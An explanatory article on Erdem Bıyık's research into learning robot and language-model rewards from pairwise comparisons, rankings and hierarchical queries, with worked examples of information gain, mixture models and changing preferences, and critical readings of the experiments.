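# Erdem Bıyık's work on learning rewards from rankings, sliders and hierarchical questions

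## How does a robot learn what someone wants from comparisons?

In preference-based reward learning, a program works out what a person wants from their judgements of sample behaviour. The person watches two clips of a robot arm or a car and picks the better one, perhaps fifteen times. The program estimates a scoring rule from these choices, and the robot then acts to score well. Engineers find such rules hard to write by hand, and the right rule differs between people. For example, two people may want an arm to reach for a plate at different speeds or keep different distances from the glasses.

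Erdem Bıyık has worked on this problem since his doctorate at Stanford University, which he finished in 2022 under the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh. He now runs a research group at the University of Southern California, and Lira Lab's *People* page lists him as an assistant professor of computer science and of electrical and computer engineering. In much of his work, he studies what a program gains when people give more information than just which option they prefer.

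Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), started from a problem with demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, the older approach, a person performs a task and the program infers a scoring rule under which that performance looks good. This assumes that people can perform the task nearly perfectly. Bıyık points out that they often cannot, because a robot arm has many joints and is hard to steer by remote control. Even a skilled person's demonstration may not show what they want from the robot. Bıyık cites Basu and colleagues, who suggest that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

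In one experiment in the thesis, fifteen people used a keyboard to steer the gripper of a Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, towards a goal while keeping it low and clear of a block. One system learned from five demonstrations, and the other learned from one demonstration and fifteen comparisons. Participants judged that the robot did the task better with the second system, and they preferred that system (p < 0.05 for both). With demonstrations alone, the robot often failed to reach for the goal at all, in several cases because the program had put far too much weight on avoiding the block. But participants did not find the comparison system any easier to use (p = 0.297), and several complained about the wait of roughly 45 seconds for each new question.

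### From a choice to a probability

A trajectory is one complete behaviour of the robot from start to finish; formally, it is the sequence of states the robot passes through and actions it takes. Features are numbers that the program measures on a trajectory. In Driver, a simulated car that Bıyık uses in several papers, the features describe the car's speed, its heading, its distance from the lane centre and its distance from another car. If Φ(ξ) is the list of features of a trajectory ξ, the reward function is a weighted sum:

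R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ)

The unknown weights w represent how much each feature matters to this person and whether the person wants more or less of it. The engineer picks the features beforehand, so the weights can't capture a concern that no feature measures, however many questions the person answers.

Suppose only two features matter, speed and closeness to other cars, and trajectory A is one unit faster than trajectory B and passes one unit closer. A hurried passenger might have the weights (3.0, −0.8), so A scores 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2 higher than B. For a cautious passenger with the weights (0.8, −3.0), A scores 2.2 lower than B.

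People make mistakes, so the program does not assume that the higher score always wins. It uses the softmax rule, which psychologists and economists also use for human choice:

P(person picks A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being picked. If they differ by 2.2, the option with the higher reward has a 90% chance, so the hurried passenger picks A nine times in ten and the cautious one picks it once in ten. Multiplying the rewards by a coefficient can make the modelled person more or less reliable.

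Each answer then updates a probability distribution over the weights by Bayes' rule:

new probability of w ∝ P(answer | w) × old probability of w

Suppose the two passengers are the only candidates and start out equally likely. The person picks A. The hurried weights get 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the cautious weights get 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 90% and 10%. A second answer of the same kind raises the hurried weights to almost 99%. If the second answer instead favors the cautious weights just as strongly, the two candidates return to 50% each. No answer removes a candidate, so the method can recover from a mistaken one.

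Real weights vary continuously, so the program cannot list every candidate. Instead, it keeps a random sample of plausible weight vectors, usually about a hundred, and draws a new sample after each answer.

### Which question to ask next

An answer to a pairwise comparison provides at most one bit of information, far less than a good demonstration, so the choice of question matters a lot. In active querying, the program chooses each question by estimating how much information the answer will provide. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so Bıyık's methods are greedy, meaning they look for the best next question and ignore the ones after it.

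The dominant rule for choosing questions used to be volume removal, which Sadigh and co-authors proposed in 2017. It picks the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate weights. In practice, this is a question where the program's overall forecast is evenly split between the possible answers, much as a good player of twenty questions tries to halve the possibilities.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question that shows the same trajectory twice. The forecast of the person's answer is then exactly 50/50, but the answer teaches the robot nothing. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to get stuck on a more useful one. The rule also favours near-duplicates. If a robot might move at anything from 0 to 10 metres per second,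 it would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which few people could tell apart.

Their replacement is information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights once the person has answered. It equals a difference between two entropies, where entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is how unsure the person would be when answering, averaged over the candidate weights. A good question has a large first term and a small second one, which means the program cannot predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

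In the example of the two passengers, a question whose two trajectories have the same speed and the same closeness has a gain of 0. Both candidates predict a 50/50 answer, so H(answer) is 1 bit, and the person's own uncertainty is also 1 bit. For the question between A and B, one candidate predicts A with 90% probability and the other with 10%. The overall forecast is still 50/50, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so H(answer) is again 1 bit. But a person who answers one way nine times in ten has an uncertainty of only about 0.47 bits, so the gain is about 0.53 bits.

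Volume removal gives both questions the same score because the score depends only on the overall forecast. It is one minus the sum of the squared forecast probabilities, or 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

Information gain can also be used to decide when to stop asking questions. The designer gives each question a cost, based on the person's time or how confusing the clips are, and the program stops when no remaining question would yield enough information to justify its cost. The cost can also account for difficulty that the softmax rule misses. Under that rule, a question is hard only when the rewards are close, but two clips that differ in five ways at once may also be hard to compare. In one test, Bıyık and colleagues used a cost that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than the rest.

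The 2019 paper included a proof that asking the question with the most information gain at each step comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. Bıyık later wrote in his thesis that there is no such guarantee, because the proof's condition does not hold when questions depend on earlier answers. The evidence for this method therefore comes from experiments.

### What the experiments found

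Bıyık and colleagues ran simulations on four tasks: Driver, a robot that tosses a capsule into baskets, a Fetch arm reaching past obstacles, and an abstract linear system. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of true weights and, for each set, simulated a user who answered by the softmax rule. The program chose its questions from 500,000 ready-made pairs. The estimated weights approached the true ones faster under information gain on all four tasks.

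They also counted the simulated users' wrong answers and repeated the runs with soft choices, which let the user say "about equal". The table gives averages per simulated user, with the number of "about equal" answers in brackets.

| Task | Information gain, forced choice | Volume removal, forced choice | Information gain, soft choice | Volume removal, soft choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
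| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 (6.3) | 2.8 (11.4) |
| Driver | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 (9.0) | 2.2 (11.0) |
| Tosser | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 (8.8) | 2.0 (10.7) |
| Fetch | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 (9.1) | 2.1 (11.3) |

With forced choices, information gain led to 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers and volume removal to 5.1 to 6.0. Part of this large gap reflects how badly volume removal did, because information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than picking questions at random. Soft choices, which allow the answer "about equal", cut the errors further and sped up learning. The "about equal" answers were also useful in themselves, since learning slowed on three of the four tasks when the researchers discarded them.

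Real people then tested both methods, 15 on Driver and Tosser and 12 on a physical Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). On Driver and Tosser, those questions also included significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart. After those two tasks, they watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

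The human study is good evidence that the questions are easy to answer, but weaker evidence that the program learns well from them. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so the learning curves come only from simulated users, who follow the same softmax rule that the program assumes. The researchers also had participants rank the features before they started, to encourage consistent answers, and a household robot's owner will probably answer less consistently.

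### When the exact weights do not matter

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights as worth removing. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, including Bıyık, object to this in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), because different weights can produce the same behaviour. On an empty road, the weights of the hurried passenger and the cautious one both favour the faster trajectory, so the car drives the same way for either. Asking the passenger to choose between A and B would still yield 0.53 bits of information, but the answer would not change how the car drives.

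Their remedy is to learn the reward only up to the behaviour it leads to. The designer first chooses a measure f of how alike two reward functions are in their effects. It might check whether they predict the same answers to a set of test comparisons, or whether they rank a list of trajectories in the same way. For each possible question and each possible answer, the program considers pairs of weight vectors, w and w′, that would still be plausible after that answer. It then picks the question with the highest expected agreement:

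best question = the Q that maximises the average of f(R_w, R_w′)

Once all plausible weights lead to the same behaviour, more questions don't help, even if the weights are still uncertain. Ordinary information gain is the special case in which f depends only on the probability of the weights, not on behaviour.

Ellis and colleagues tested this in three experiments, each time learning a reward in one setting and using it in another. The first was synthetic, with 15 features whose distribution shifted between the two settings. In the second, the program learned where to hold a feeding spoon from clips of one model of robot arm, then applied this to a different model. In the third, it learned what makes writing good from comments on a Reddit forum about pets' health, then applied this to a philosophy forum. The new rule beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%.

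All the answers were simulated, and about 95% of them agreed with the true reward, conditions that would help any method. The experiments also concentrate on changes of setting, where information gain should perform worst, and the advantage over it may well shrink when a robot learns and works in the same place. Oddly, in the Reddit test, the version built to predict answers beat the version built to match rankings, even on the measure the second was built for. The researchers suspect the greedy search is the cause. Still, the objection seems right, since it isn't worth a person's time to separate two sets of weights that never lead to different actions.

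### What one comparison leaves out

Even with better questions, the person can give only the same kinds of answers, and the program still assumes that a single, fixed w explains all of them. If two passengers share the car and one picks A while the other picks B, the update puts the candidates back at 50% each, as if one person had made a mistake. Because the program doesn't record who is answering, it can't detect that the passengers want different things. Rankings of several trajectories, combined with a model that allows for several reward functions, can help separate the two sets of preferences.

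A pick also doesn't show how strong the preference is. A passenger who slightly prefers A and one who finds B intolerable give the same answer. The program can infer the difference only by asking more questions, whereas a slider lets the person state it immediately.

The order of the answers also has no effect on what the program learns, because Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities, and a product is the same in any order. So the program can't distinguish a passenger who wanted speed until another car cut in from one who wavered at random. To detect that kind of change, it needs linked questions that keep track of what happened just before each choice.

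## How can rankings show that people want different things?

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), by Vivek Myers, Bıyık, Nima Anari and Dorsa Sadigh, uses a shelving task to show what goes wrong when a program pools answers from people who disagree. A Fetch robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit, but it is so full that the robot may knock other fruit off. The top shelf has some room but usually holds cooked meals. The bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys.

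Suppose one person wants the banana away from the toys and so prefers high shelves, while another wants it away from the meals and prefers low ones. Suppose also that the reward depends only on height, which is 1 for the top shelf, 0 for the middle and −1 for the bottom. The weight on height is positive for one person and equally negative for the other. If a program fits one weight to both people's answers, that weight ends up near 0, and all three shelves get about the same reward. The robot may then pick the full middle shelf, which is neither person's first choice.

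Myers and colleagues pool people's answers and use a program to work out which reward functions could have produced the mixture. Each distinct reward function is a mode, and the whole set is a multimodal reward ("multimodal" here doesn't refer to images or sound). Learning a separate reward for each person, they argue, would divide scarce data, and one person can have several sets of preferences, like a timid driver who becomes aggressive when in a hurry. Sorting the answers by hand is also hard, since it is often unclear which driving counts as aggressive.

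### A model of several rankers

In a ranking query, a person orders K trajectories from best to worst. The Plackett–Luce model treats this as a series of choices. The person picks the best of the K trajectories by the softmax rule, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If ξ₁ is the top choice, ξ₂ the next and so on, a person in mode m, with weights ω_m, gives this ranking with probability

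P(ranking | m) = product over i of exp(ω_m·Φ(ξᵢ)) / (sum over j ≥ i of exp(ω_m·Φ(ξⱼ)))

With K = 2, this is the ordinary rule for a pairwise comparison.

The program does not know which mode an answer came from, only that mode m produces some unknown share α_m of the answers. So it averages over the M modes:

P(ranking) = α₁ P(ranking | 1) + … + α_M P(ranking | M)

The method has to learn every set of reward weights ω_m and every share α_m. The shares are proportions of answers, not people, so someone who answers twice as often counts twice as much.

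### From two shelves to three

If the two people have weights of +ln 4 and −ln 4 and each provides half the answers, the pooled answers split 50/50 on every pair of shelves. For the person who likes high shelves, the exponentials of the rewards for the top, middle and bottom shelves (A, B and C) are 4, 1 and ¼. This person picks A over B with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 80%, and the other person does so with probability 20%, which averages 50%. For A against C, the probabilities are 94% and 6%, which also average 50%, and B against C works the same way as A against B. People who did not care about shelves would give the same pooled answers, so no number of anonymous pairwise comparisons can tell the two situations apart.

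Rankings of all three shelves can show that people want different things. The person who likes high shelves puts A first with probability 4/5.25 = 0.762 and then B above C with probability 0.8, so this person gives the ranking ABC with probability 0.610.

| Ranking | Likes high shelves | Likes low shelves | Pooled | Everyone indifferent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABC | 0.610 | 0.010 | 0.310 | 0.167 |
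| ACB | 0.152 | 0.038 | 0.095 | 0.167 |
| BAC | 0.179 | 0.011 | 0.095 | 0.167 |
| BCA | 0.011 | 0.179 | 0.095 | 0.167 |
| CAB | 0.038 | 0.152 | 0.095 | 0.167 |
| CBA | 0.010 | 0.610 | 0.310 | 0.167 |

Each pair of shelves still splits 50/50 in these pooled rankings, but each ranking also shows how several judgements by the same person go together. Of the rankings that put A above B, 62% also put B above C. If people were indifferent between the shelves, only a third would.

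Pairwise comparisons can also show that people want different things, as long as we know which answers came from the same person. If each person chooses between A and B and then between B and C, someone who picked A will pick B the second time with probability 68%, compared with 50% if people were indifferent. Myers and colleagues suggest that people could build a ranking from several pairwise comparisons, or by repeatedly picking the best item left.

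A ranking also makes it easier to tell who gave the answer. The chance that it came from the person who likes high shelves is 80% after a choice of A over B, and 98% after the ranking ABC.

### How many items are enough?

Distinguishing two modes from indifference is easier than recovering the modes' weights and shares, because a different pair of modes might produce the same six probabilities. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved that rankings of 2M − 1 or fewer items cannot identify every mixture of M modes, so three items are too few for two modes. They also proved that four items are enough.

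For larger numbers of modes they proved something weaker. With at least six items, a mixture is generically identifiable if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Rankings of six items cover two modes (2! = 2), and rankings of eight cover six (3! = 6). "Generically" means that exceptions may exist but are vanishingly rare: weights and shares drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At K = 4 the formula gives only one mode, although four items can identify two.

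Zhao and colleagues assumed that people rank the full set of items, but a robot may have hundreds of trajectories and can show only a few at a time. Myers and colleagues extended the bound to this case, where K is now the number of trajectories in each query. The bound guarantees recovery only if people give unlimited answers and their rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model.

People do not always have to rank every item. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, proved that two modes are identifiable if people name their top three items in order, or if some name their top two and others compare pairs. Rankings of four items taken from a longer list are also enough, but rankings of three items chosen this way are not.

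### Choosing six trajectories to rank

Myers and colleagues used queries of six trajectories (K = 6). A library of 1,000 trajectories contains more than a quadrillion sets of six, and a person can rank each set in 720 ways. The program cannot compute the information gain of every query, so it estimates the gain for a small number of them.

The method starts by drawing 100 plausible explanations of the answers so far, each a full set of weights and shares. It draws them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that spends more time on more probable explanations. Several explanations always fit equally well, because swapping the names of two modes changes no prediction, and a single walk can get stuck on one of them. The researchers therefore run 100 separate walks of 200 steps and keep only the end point of each.

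For a candidate query Q, the program then simulates one ranking xᵢ from each explanation θᵢ and calculates

estimated gain = average over i of log [ P(xᵢ | Q, θᵢ) / (average over j of P(xᵢ | Q, θⱼ)) ]

The gain is large when the ranking simulated from each explanation is likely under that explanation and unlikely under most of the others. This is the same quantity as for pairwise comparisons, but with simulated rankings the program doesn't have to add up all 720 possibilities.

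The program searches for a good query using simulated annealing. It starts with a random set of six trajectories and swaps one at a time, sometimes accepting a worse set early on so that it does not settle too soon. It runs ten such searches of 30 steps each and uses the best query it finds. As with pairwise comparisons, this greedy search is not guaranteed to be near-optimal.

### Results with simulated and real people

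The researchers tested the method on the banana task, using 351 trajectories of the real Fetch robot, and on 1,000 trajectories from LunarLander, a simple computer game in which a spacecraft lands on a pad.

Bıyık and his colleagues first tested whether the program needs two modes, meaning a separate set of weights for each expert. In simulations with 100 pairs of experts and 15 randomly chosen rankings per pair, the error in the weights fell steadily when the program assumed two modes. When it assumed one, the median error stayed roughly flat and the mean rose. The one-mode result was almost guaranteed, because the error adds up the distances from the single learned set of weights to both true sets, and one set can't match two different ones.

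In tests of active querying with 75 simulated pairs of experts, choosing queries by information gain beat choosing them at random on held-out log-likelihood, which measures how much probability the learned model gives to rankings it was not trained on. Information gain needed about 35% less data than random queries to reach the same final score in LunarLander, and about 25% less on Fetch. Volume removal did worse than random queries in LunarLander, and information gain needed about 60% less data than volume removal there. The error in the weights also fell faster with information gain in LunarLander, but the difference on Fetch was not significant. The researchers suggest that the Fetch library may be too small, or its trajectories too extreme, for the choice of query to matter much.

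They also trained LunarLander controllers on the learned rewards and scored them using the true rewards. Controllers scored higher when the rewards were learned from queries chosen by information gain than from random queries (p < 0.05).

In the LunarLander user study, 24 people ranked trajectories under instructions either to land softly on the pad or to stay in the air as long as possible. The instruction changed at random from query to query, and the program was not given it. When queries were chosen by information gain, the program learned as much from 9 or 10 rankings as it did from 15 with random queries, or about 35% fewer. In the banana task, 26 people worked in 13 pairs, and the program was not told which partner had given each ranking. It learned faster early on with information gain (p < 0.05), but the two methods performed about equally after 15 rankings, and information gain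 needed only about 10% fewer rankings.

Two further simulations went beyond what the theory covers or assumes. In the first, the program learned five modes from rankings of six items, though the bound covers only two modes at that size. Information gain still did far better than the alternatives. The second also had five true modes, but the program was set to learn one, three, five or seven. It predicted best with five and seven, and only the one-mode setting was significantly worse. This suggests that assuming too many modes is safer than assuming too few. But the researchers scored this test on prediction alone, so a program with the wrong number of modes may predict rankings well even if its modes don't match any real group of people.

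The designer still has to set the number of modes in advance. Myers and colleagues propose trying several values and comparing the fits, which seems reasonable but requires enough answers to tell them apart.

The evidence from real people that two modes beat one is weaker than the simulations suggest. In an appendix, the researchers compared their mixture with a single reward on the random rankings from the user studies. In LunarLander, the mixture scored significantly better, at −5.91 against −8.23 for the single reward. But guessing uniformly among the 720 rankings would score −6.58 in natural logarithms, so the single reward did worse than guessing. It was a weak baseline, built by adding up the features of each person's top choice and ignoring the rest of the ranking. On the banana task, the scores were −4.70 and −5.21, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). This matters because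 people expressed their own preferences in the banana task, while in LunarLander the researchers created the two modes through the instructions.

The user studies also did not test rankings against pairwise comparisons. In both conditions, people ranked six items at a time, and only the program's method of choosing the items differed. Sorting six clips takes about ten well-chosen pairwise comparisons, so a fair test would give people the same amount of time with each format and let the program know which comparisons came from the same person. Without such a test, the case for rankings over comparisons linked by person rests on convenience.

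### Raters who disagree about chatbots

The same problem arises on a much larger scale with language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask many people to compare pairs of responses, fit a reward model to their choices and then train the language model to score well on it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey whose co-authors include Bıyık and Sadigh, lists using one reward function for a diverse society among RLHF's fundamental limitations. It cites studies in which raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. Standard methods treat the disagreement as noise, so where people really differ, the reward model follows the majority. The survey also cites a 2016 proof by Zhao and colleagues as showing that binary preferences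 cannot identify a mixture of reward functions without additional context.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal even the average reward across users, which a developer might settle for when building one chatbot for everyone. Suppose 70% of answers favour response A over B. If everyone has the same reward function, A's reward is higher by ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. But if half the users would pick A 90% of the time and the other half are indifferent, the answers still split 70/30, while the average difference in reward is 1.10.

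In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) suggest asking each rater for their favourite of three responses instead of two. Their proof that pairs fail uses two equal groups with opposite weights, as in the shelf example. In that example, a pick from three would expose the split, since the pooled answers put the middle shelf first 19% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. For the general case, they rely on a 2012 econometrics theorem, which shows that one such pick per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people.

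This seems to contradict Zhao and Xia's result that choices among three items cannot identify two modes, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Zhao and Xia let every item have its own unrelated value. The econometric theorem requires rewards to be weighted sums of features, and those features to vary freely across options, so answers about one set of options also constrain answers about other sets. Robot rewards in Bıyık's work are weighted sums too, so his method may not need rankings of six items. But a finite library of trajectories does not meet the theorem's requirement that features vary freely.

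Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each simulated user gave one answer. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each user's type and training a language model for each type. The table shows how often the best model for each personality favoured that personality's preferred phrase.

| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
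| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Learned types, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Learned types, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The single model did little better than chance for the two opposite personalities, because their answers cancelled out, and it mostly fit the third. Using choices among three options improved the results for both opposites, but models trained with the true types still did far better. Part of the improvement may have come from the extra information in a choice among three options compared with a choice between two.

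Pairwise comparisons can work when the program knows which ones came from the same person. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that enough varied comparisons from one person reveal that person's weights, though the number required grows with the number of features. In a second test, they simulated users from four countries answering 32 survey questions each. The types learned from pairwise choices alone were 71% to 77% accurate, about as good as training with the countries known. But a single model was nearly as accurate, at 68% to 75%, so these users may not have differed enough for this to be a hard test.

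It may even be enough to ask some raters the same question twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, start from a 50/50 split and note that it could come from people choosing at random, from two camps with firm and opposite views, or from people who have no preference but must pick something. Anonymous binary answers cannot separate these cases. They prove that repeated questions reveal how much of the disagreement is lasting:

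disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = ½ × lasting disagreement

Lasting disagreement here means the variance across people's average answers, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. In the shelf example, two random answers about A and B differ 50% of the time, but two answers from the same person differ only 32% of the time. Lasting disagreement is twice this gap of 18 percentage points, or 0.36. Detecting hidden ties as well requires letting raters state no preference, as with the "about equal" answer in Bıyık's soft choices.

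Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data built to match their proofs. Real raters may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their views look firmer than they are. The method also assumes that a rater's preferences stay fixed between the two answers, so it would count a real change of mind as noise.

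## Can a robot learn preferences that change with events?

People may change their minds because something has happened, so a change of mind is not always noise. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (2019), by Chandrayee Basu, Bıyık, Zhixun He, Mukesh Singhal and Dorsa Sadigh, presents a method for learning preferences that shift in response to events. In the thesis *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (2019), Basu gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who sees another driver trying to merge and wants the car to slow down and make room. The other driver cuts in close and then dawdles. The frustrated passenger now wants the car to speed up and overtake.

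A program that models preferences with one fixed set of weights treats the conflict between these two wishes as noise, even though the passenger may have meant both.

### A reward function for each mood

Basu and colleagues define reward dynamics as a set of reward functions, one for each of a person's modes, and mode-utility functions that govern moves between modes. A mode is a mood, such as cooperative or competitive. In mode m, the person has weights w_m and chooses by the usual softmax rule.

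The mode-utility function, U_m(ξ) = θ_m·Φ(ξ), measures how well mode m would have suited what just happened. Suppose another car cuts in front of a calm driver. The driver may think that an aggressive person would have kept a shorter gap and shut the other car out, and so become aggressive. Not everyone would, so the model makes the change a matter of probability:

P(m → m′ after ξ) ∝ exp(U_m′(ξ)) × G(m, m′)

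G is a table of how likely each move between modes is in itself, and the designer fills it in beforehand. It can let people move freely, keep them in one mode, or allow only gradual moves, such as from defensive to neutral but not straight to aggressive. The program learns w and θ from the answers.

### Linking the questions

A hierarchical query gives each choice a history, from which the program can estimate the person's mood:

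1. The person watches one opening trajectory, which is meant to reset their mood, and answers nothing.
2. The person picks between two trajectories that continue from the end of the opening one.
3. The person picks again, between two trajectories that continue from the end of the one they just chose.

The general model allows more comparisons and more modes. In their experiments, Basu and colleagues used two of each and let people move freely between the modes. If ξ₀ is the opening trajectory and ξ₁ is the first one the person chose, the probability of the answers a₁ and a₂ is

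P(a₁, a₂) = sum over m₁, m₂ of P(m₁ | ξ₀) P(a₁ | m₁) P(m₂ | ξ₁) P(a₂ | m₂)

The program never observes the moods, so it adds up all four possible sequences.

In this example with invented numbers, one person has two moods, cautious and hurried, with the same weights as the two passengers in the first example. In each comparison, the person chooses whether the car gives way or goes ahead. As before, the person follows the weights 90% of the time, choosing to give way when cautious and to go ahead when hurried.

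Suppose that after a first trajectory in calm traffic, the cautious mode's utility is 2.2 higher than the hurried mode's, so the person is cautious with probability 90%. If the car then gives way and the other driver cuts in and drives slowly, the hurried mode's utility becomes 2.2 higher, and the person is hurried with probability 90%. If the car goes ahead instead, traffic stays calm and the person is still cautious with probability 90%.

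The person first gives way with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After the other driver cuts in, the person goes ahead with the same probability, so this pair of answers has probability 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.67. For someone who is always cautious, the same pair has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

| Answers | Mood follows events | Always cautious | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give way, give way | 0.148 | 0.810 | 0.479 |
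| Give way, go ahead | 0.672 | 0.090 | 0.381 |
| Go ahead, give way | 0.148 | 0.090 | 0.119 |
| Go ahead, go ahead | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.021 |

If the program starts with even odds on the two explanations and the person gives way and then goes ahead, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the changing-mood explanation to 0.672 / (0.672 + 0.090) ≈ 88%.

The real program samples many candidate values of w and θ with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. To choose the next query, it averages the candidates' predictions, as in the last column, and applies volume removal to the pair of answers. The score is again one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, or about 0.61 for the query in the illustration. The maximum is 0.75, when all four pairs are equally likely. A query with identical options at both steps would also score 0.75, so volume removal has the same flaw here as before. Bıyık notes that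 information gain could replace volume removal here too.

### Hundreds of queries for simulated users

Basu and colleagues tested the method on a version of Driver, the simulated car, that adds a fifth feature, distance from the road's edge. With two modes, the program has to learn 15 numbers instead of 5: two sets of reward weights, plus the difference between the two sets of mode-utility weights.

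They first simulated ideal users, who always gave the more probable answer and moved to the more probable mode. The program chose queries from a database of 10,000, either by volume removal or at random. The table shows the alignment between learned and true weights after 600 queries, averaged over five sets of true weights. An alignment of 1 means the two point in the same direction.

| What the program learned | Volume removal | Random choice |
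| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward weights, mode 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Reward weights, mode 2 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Mode-utility difference | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Active querying helped with the second mode and made little difference otherwise. The program was worst at learning the transitions, which are the main reason to use this model instead of a simpler one. Six hundred queries also require a person to make 1,200 comparisons and watch 3,000 trajectories, far more than a passenger would put up with.

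With noisy users, who answered according to the model's probabilities, the program still learned both sets of reward weights, but it again learned the transitions between modes slowly. Basu attributes this to label switching, in which the program confuses one mode with the other. The researchers had imposed an ordering on the modes to prevent this, but it did not fully work. The program also learned a mode faster when the user spent more time in it.

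### Did real passengers change their preferences?

Ten people took part in the user study. The researchers first learned general reward dynamics from 50 hierarchical queries and used them as the starting point for every participant, so that the car would drive roughly legally from the start. They then learned each participant's weights and asked for ratings.

Each rating question began with a trajectory intended to set the person's mood, followed by five possible continuations. Two were optimised for the person's two learned reward functions, two for randomly altered versions of these, and one for weights drawn much more widely around one of the learned sets. People rated how much they agreed with the statement "I would like to ride this car" for each continuation on a seven-point scale.

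The trajectories for the learned rewards got the highest ratings, and the difference was statistically significant. But each person's two learned modes were similar. Both favoured speed and keeping away from other cars, and their average rewards differed by only 6% to 12%. People sometimes preferred the trajectory for one mode and sometimes the other, but the researchers did not find that these preferences depended significantly on the modes.

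The high ratings suggest that the program learned roughly how people like a car to drive, but the study did not show that preferences change. A single reward function might have done equally well, and the researchers did not fit one to the same answers for comparison. Basu's thesis does compare two methods directly, but for a different type of question, in which people also said which feature mattered most to their choice. Participants picked the trajectory learned from these questions over the one learned from comparisons alone 74% of the time.

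The researchers write in the abstract of their 2019 paper that reward dynamics "can match human preferences accurately". The ratings support this for the reward functions, but not for the transitions between them. In his thesis, Bıyık calls the results on changing preferences inconclusive.

The study is not good evidence that preferences stay fixed, either. Basu points out that legal driving covers a very small part of the space of possible rewards. Most of the queries went to finding that part, and separating two moods within it would take more queries. Bıyık adds that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. The shared starting point may also have mattered, because if its two modes were already close, a modest number of answers would probably not have separated them.

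A more direct test would show people the same two options after a calm opening and after one in which another driver cuts in. If they choose differently, their preferences depend on events, regardless of the weights the program learns. Weights alone are hard to interpret because different weights can explain similar choices. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this problem with a simulated passenger called Bob. Acceleration also affected motion sickness, so the learned weights could not be used to estimate the coefficients that defined Bob's reactions.

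### What the designer has to know

In the mixture model of Myers and colleagues, each mode produces a fixed share of the answers, whereas in reward dynamics the share depends on what just happened. The person in the illustration gives way 82% of the time after calm traffic and 18% of the time after the other driver cuts in, while a mixture with equal fixed shares predicts 50% in both cases. Reward dynamics can therefore explain why a mood changes, and the program can use the event to help infer which mood produced each answer.

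Basu argues that modelling the transitions solves the identifiability problem with pairwise comparisons. The thesis doesn't prove this, though, and it lists the lack of a guarantee for larger numbers of modes as a limitation.

Reward dynamics requires the designer to know in advance what might change someone's mood, because the mode-utility functions can use only the features that the program measures. If a passenger becomes impatient after a phone call about a missed meeting, the program can only attribute the change to the traffic or treat it as noise. An engineer who knows the cause could get a similar effect from one fixed reward function by adding a feature such as "speed just after another car cuts in". Reward dynamics saves the engineer from listing every such combination, but it needs enough answers to learn the transitions.

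In the version used in the experiments, people can also move freely between the two modes, so their mood during the second comparison depends only on the trajectory just before it, not on whether they were already angry or calm. The formula for the two answers then splits into two factors, one per comparison. Two unlinked comparisons, each with its own opening trajectory, would therefore give the program the same kind of information. Linking them becomes important when G makes some moves between modes impossible, because the earlier mood then affects the later one.

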